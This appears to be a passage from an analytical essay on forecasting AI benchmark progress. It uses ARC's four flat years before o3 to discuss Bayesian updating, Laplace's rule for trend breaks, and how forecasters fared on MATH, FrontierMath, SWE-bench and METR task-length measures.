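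The table is slightly oversimplified, because somebody could have found the missing ingredient during those four years. If the chance of that was 10% a year, the chance of four years without it was 0.9⁴ = 66%, and the missing-ingredient row should use 59% (90% of 66%). The probabilities then become 38% for a missing ingredient and 58% for decades of difficulty. At 30% a year, they become 18% and 76%. The four-year wait was therefore good evidence against an ingredient that was easy to find, but weak evidence against one that was hard to find.

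It therefore matters how hard people had tried to solve ARC, and the public record is a poor guide to that. Chollet told Patel that the big labs had tried ARC, got bad results and published nothing. If he was right, people had tried harder than it appeared, which makes the pessimistic forecasts a little more reasonable.

### What could tell them apart

To tell the two explanations apart, a forecaster needed evidence that was likely under one and unlikely under the other, such as a new method that sharply raised the scores.

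Greenblatt's 43% with GPT-4o, a model that scored 5% on its own, came within weeks of the contest's opening and looks like such an observation. But the brute-force programs of 2020 had together solved 49% of the private set, and Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large part of the benchmark was too open to brute-force search to be a useful signal. If they were right, a program could score 43% by solving the half of the puzzles that are open to such search, and the other half might still be hard for decades.

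The contest results were also misleading about the value of extra computation. The public leaderboard allowed entrants about $10,000 of computation and the Kaggle contest about $10, yet the best scores were 53.6% and 55.5% respectively. Chollet and colleagues took this to mean that massive computation might not be necessary. A forecaster could just as easily have concluded that extra computation added little beyond 55%. Within weeks, o3-preview beat both scores by at least 20 points, at a cost that ARC Prize said at the time was within the same $10,000 limit.

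OpenAI's o1 models were better evidence because they had been trained in a new way. In September, o1-preview scored 18%, more than three times GPT-4o's score. But that was only four points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, and the standard error of that difference is about five points. A cautious forecaster might say the result was twice as likely if ARC needed one missing ingredient as it was if ARC would stay hard for decades.

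The full o1 followed on 5 December, and in ARC Prize's later figures its score rose at each step as the model reasoned for longer. That would be odd if ARC was decades away and natural if time to reason was what earlier models had lacked. Suppose it was four times as likely under a missing ingredient. Starting from the 38% and 58% above, the odds of a missing ingredient against decades of difficulty go from

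0.66 to 1, to 1.3 to 1, to 5.2 to 1.

If we exclude the possibility that larger models were enough, the probability of a missing ingredient rises from 40% to 57% in September and 84% in early December. The multipliers behind these figures are judgements, and ARC Prize read the September result differently, making a pessimistic forecast after o1-preview. The clearest evidence arrived only fifteen days before o3, and it left open how high the next score would be.

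### Leaving room for a break

A forecast can include the possibility of a new method explicitly. Let *p* be the chance that one arrives before the date in question. The expected score is then

*p* × (score with a new method) + (1 − *p*) × (score on the old trend).

The hard part is choosing *p*. One crude answer is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something from very few trials. If an event has happened in *k* of *n* trials, the rule puts its chance next time at (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Treating the four flat years as four trials without a break gives

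(0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/6 a year.

For June 2025, a year after the contest opened, the old trend gives about 6%. If a new method would score 50% on average, the expected score is

(1/6 × 50%) + (5/6 × 6.25%) ≈ 13.5%.

The forecast is a five-in-six chance of a score near 6% and a one-in-six chance of a much higher one, so the average of 13.5% is not itself a likely score. If a new method had a one-in-five chance of reaching 85% in its first year, the chance of 85% by June 2025 was 1/30, or about 3%.

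The four forecasters on Metaculus had estimated a 25% chance of an 85% score by late June 2025. They may have been considering purpose-built programs, which already solved more than 40% of the puzzles, whereas the calculation above uses only the scores of directly prompted models.

Laplace's rule and Knoop's rule are nearly the same. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of no break in *s* more years after *n* years without one is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 1 + *s*), which is Knoop's formula with *t* = *n* + 1. Both rules therefore have the weakness of treating every year alike, although the money, the number of entrants and the size of the models all changed between 2020 and 2024. Neither takes account of what a forecaster might know about current research, such as the idea of using reinforcement learning to make language models reason, which Patel's friends already held.

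The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on what counts as a break. According to Chollet and colleagues, systems that write the answer grid directly first scored above zero in late 2023, thanks to Cole and Osman. If their test-time training counts as a break, there was one in four years, and the estimate doubles to (1 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/3. Before any evidence, the rule also gives a 50% chance of a break in the first year, which is higher than most people in 2019 would have guessed for ARC.

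Once a break has happened, *p* no longer matters, and the forecaster has to estimate how far the new method will go. In mid-December 2024, a forecaster might have given even odds to a stronger successor to o1 by the middle of 2025, expecting an average score of 60% if it arrived and 40% if it didn't. The overall expected score would have been 50%, about 26 points below what the cheaper o3 setting scored that same month but eight times the straight-line forecast.

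A newer dispute about AI in general also depends on the choice of *p*. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. One curve is for the abilities of base models and the other is for reasoning. The base-model curve passes its steepest point just after the release of o1-preview, and the reasoning curve is due to do so soon. The paper's forecast of a plateau depends on no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, which amounts to setting *p* near zero. METR's own curve is a continuing exponential.

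The S-shaped curves fit better than the paper's alternatives, but this is weak evidence because the comparison used the same data the curves were fitted to. There has been little sign of a plateau since then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best model METR had measured by 20 April 2026 had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

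Another way to handle breaks in a trend is to combine several benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale of ability, because each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty and soon becomes too easy. Extending the trend on that scale in a straight line gives a gain of 1.8 units over three years, twice the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5. A combined scale is less likely to stay flat for four years, since some of its tests will be at the right level of difficulty. But the trend can still depend on new methods. Every model that advanced the frontier after the study's October 2024 cutoff was a reasoning model.

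### What the flat curve was evidence of

Chollet's narrower claim, that larger pretraining runs alone would not solve ARC, holds up well. Larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones, but reasoning training and extra computation at test time raised scores sharply. Chollet and colleagues wrote that no system that produced answers directly, without test-time training, had passed 11%, although their table lists Claude at 14%. Either way, four years of slow progress were good reason to doubt that a larger GPT-4o would reach 85%.

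Chollet and colleagues also concluded, much more broadly, that "progress towards AGI had stalled during this period". Scores on other benchmarks had risen steeply in the same years, but Chollet regarded those benchmarks as tests of memorised knowledge and reasoning patterns. The dispute is therefore over whether ARC was the only benchmark that measured progress towards AGI.

François Chollet's account of o3 undermines the wider claim that progress had stalled. He wrote for ARC Prize in December 2024 that language models already had more than enough knowledge and lacked only the ability to recombine it. If so, models gained one of the two things o3 needed during the flat years, but their ARC scores didn't rise because the other was still missing. Work on the missing ability was probably under way too, since OpenAI had o1-preview ready by September 2024. When laboratories keep their research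 private, a flat score does not imply that research has stalled.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats ARC as one of several cases in which AI progress surprised experts, and concludes that unpredictability makes every other risk from AI worse. Its other example from late 2024 is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which o3 raised the best score from 2% to 25%. The jump supports the point about surprise, but FrontierMath had come out only the month before, so it had no flat curve for forecasters to extend. In both cases, a low score was a poor guide to the next one.

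Sceptics can object that the slow trend never ended, because GPT-4o and o3-preview differed in ARC training and test-time compute, so their scores are not comparable. Shortly before o3 appeared, Chollet and colleagues wrote that a search-based system can always score higher with more computation, so a score describes a method at a particular compute budget. The systems in the flat series ran with close to the minimum test-time compute.

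This objection makes the break from the trend smaller but does not remove it. The released o3, which OpenAI said it had not trained directly on ARC, scored 53% at its medium setting in April 2025. It came eleven months after GPT-4o and scored 48 points higher on the same hundred puzzles, while the straight line predicted a gain of about one point. The released model still used far more computation per puzzle than GPT-4o, but people could buy it and run it with that much computation.

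The word "collapse" fits less well for the best score by any kind of system, which had been rising at an increasing rate for most of a year before o3-preview. The last increase was still the largest, but it looks less surprising.

### How forecasters did on other benchmarks

ARC was not an isolated miss. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) took part in a large tournament on risks to humanity. Some of the questions were about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what eventually happened:

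| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% and 24.6%. The same advances in language models lie behind all four failures, so the failures are not independent. Forecasters who underestimated language models would be wrong on every row.

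Extending a trend is tempting because, on most subjects, a flat curve usually stays flat. Across all 38 questions resolved so far in the same tournament, including those on climate and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities.

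The machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran earlier forecasting contests on MATH and other benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and there too the results were far above what most forecasters had thought plausible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters he hired missed by the widest margin, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims instead that experts did worse than forecasters, but the 2022 tournament supports the first account.

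An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found a similar split by subject. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

After o3, forecasts got closer for a while. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers and expecting rapid progress:

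| Benchmark | Best score before the forecasts, including o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasts for two of the five benchmarks were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Scores on these benchmarks were already rising when people made their forecasts, which made them easier to predict than ARC scores in mid-2024. Epoch AI thought the large miss on Cybench came partly from forecasters who focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. Some had also expected companies to hold back high scores, which would suggest that their models could be used for cyberattacks.

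Forecasts from broader panels were still too low. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

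That miss is real but smaller than it looks. A reader commented under the article that the set held only 15 problems, so 14% means two problems and 33% means five. The four leading models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI systems had already solved. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result, though trying several models makes one lucky run more likely.

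The panel's forecast of METR's measure began to look too low even sooner. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a task a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5, or a doubling about every seven months. Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Todd gives a convincing explanation for this kind of error. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend did last. He had forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His approach was still reasonable, because the old trend would have been the better guide if the speed-up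 had been temporary.

### Expecting every flat curve to jump

The opposite mistake is to treat a flat curve as a sign that a jump is coming. In 2022, the same groups of forecasters who were too cautious about AI made this mistake about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

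The 421 people in the 2025 survey also expected public concern to rise sharply. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but the actual figure was 0.625%. Epoch AI notes that some of those who guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified had argued that scores rise quickly to the top once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Many people drew that lesson from ARC, but on SWE-bench Verified it led to guesses about seven points too high.

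AI systems can make the same mistake. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a test that raised the threshold in a question about a code-editing benchmark to 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had found results of about 85% but still answered yes, reasoning that rapid progress made 90% more likely than not.

People who expected very fast progress have also been somewhat early. *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, included many measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create the scenario, found that events had moved at about 65% of its pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and the range of 70% to 90% that Todd cites comes from the same group's blog. Todd found that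 what the heads of AI companies promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. These errors are much smaller than those of the forecasters who extended ARC's flat line, and the people who made them expected a jump and were right about its direction.

Benchmarks that stayed flat through the arrival of reasoning models are harder to find. ARC-AGI-2 stayed flat for most of 2025 and then rose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes another possible case, ClockBench, which asks models to read the time from pictures of analogue clocks. The best model got 50.1% right and people got 90.1%. These scores come from one point in time, so they show a large gap on an easy task but not whether the gap is closing.

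The shortage of examples may be misleading. Chollet told Patel that researchers flock to benchmarks that are already fairly tractable, and that after one group makes an initial breakthrough, others try to beat it. If he is right, the tests that people remember are mostly those on which somebody made progress. A forecaster who estimates *p* from the famous cases, including ARC, will tend to set it too high.
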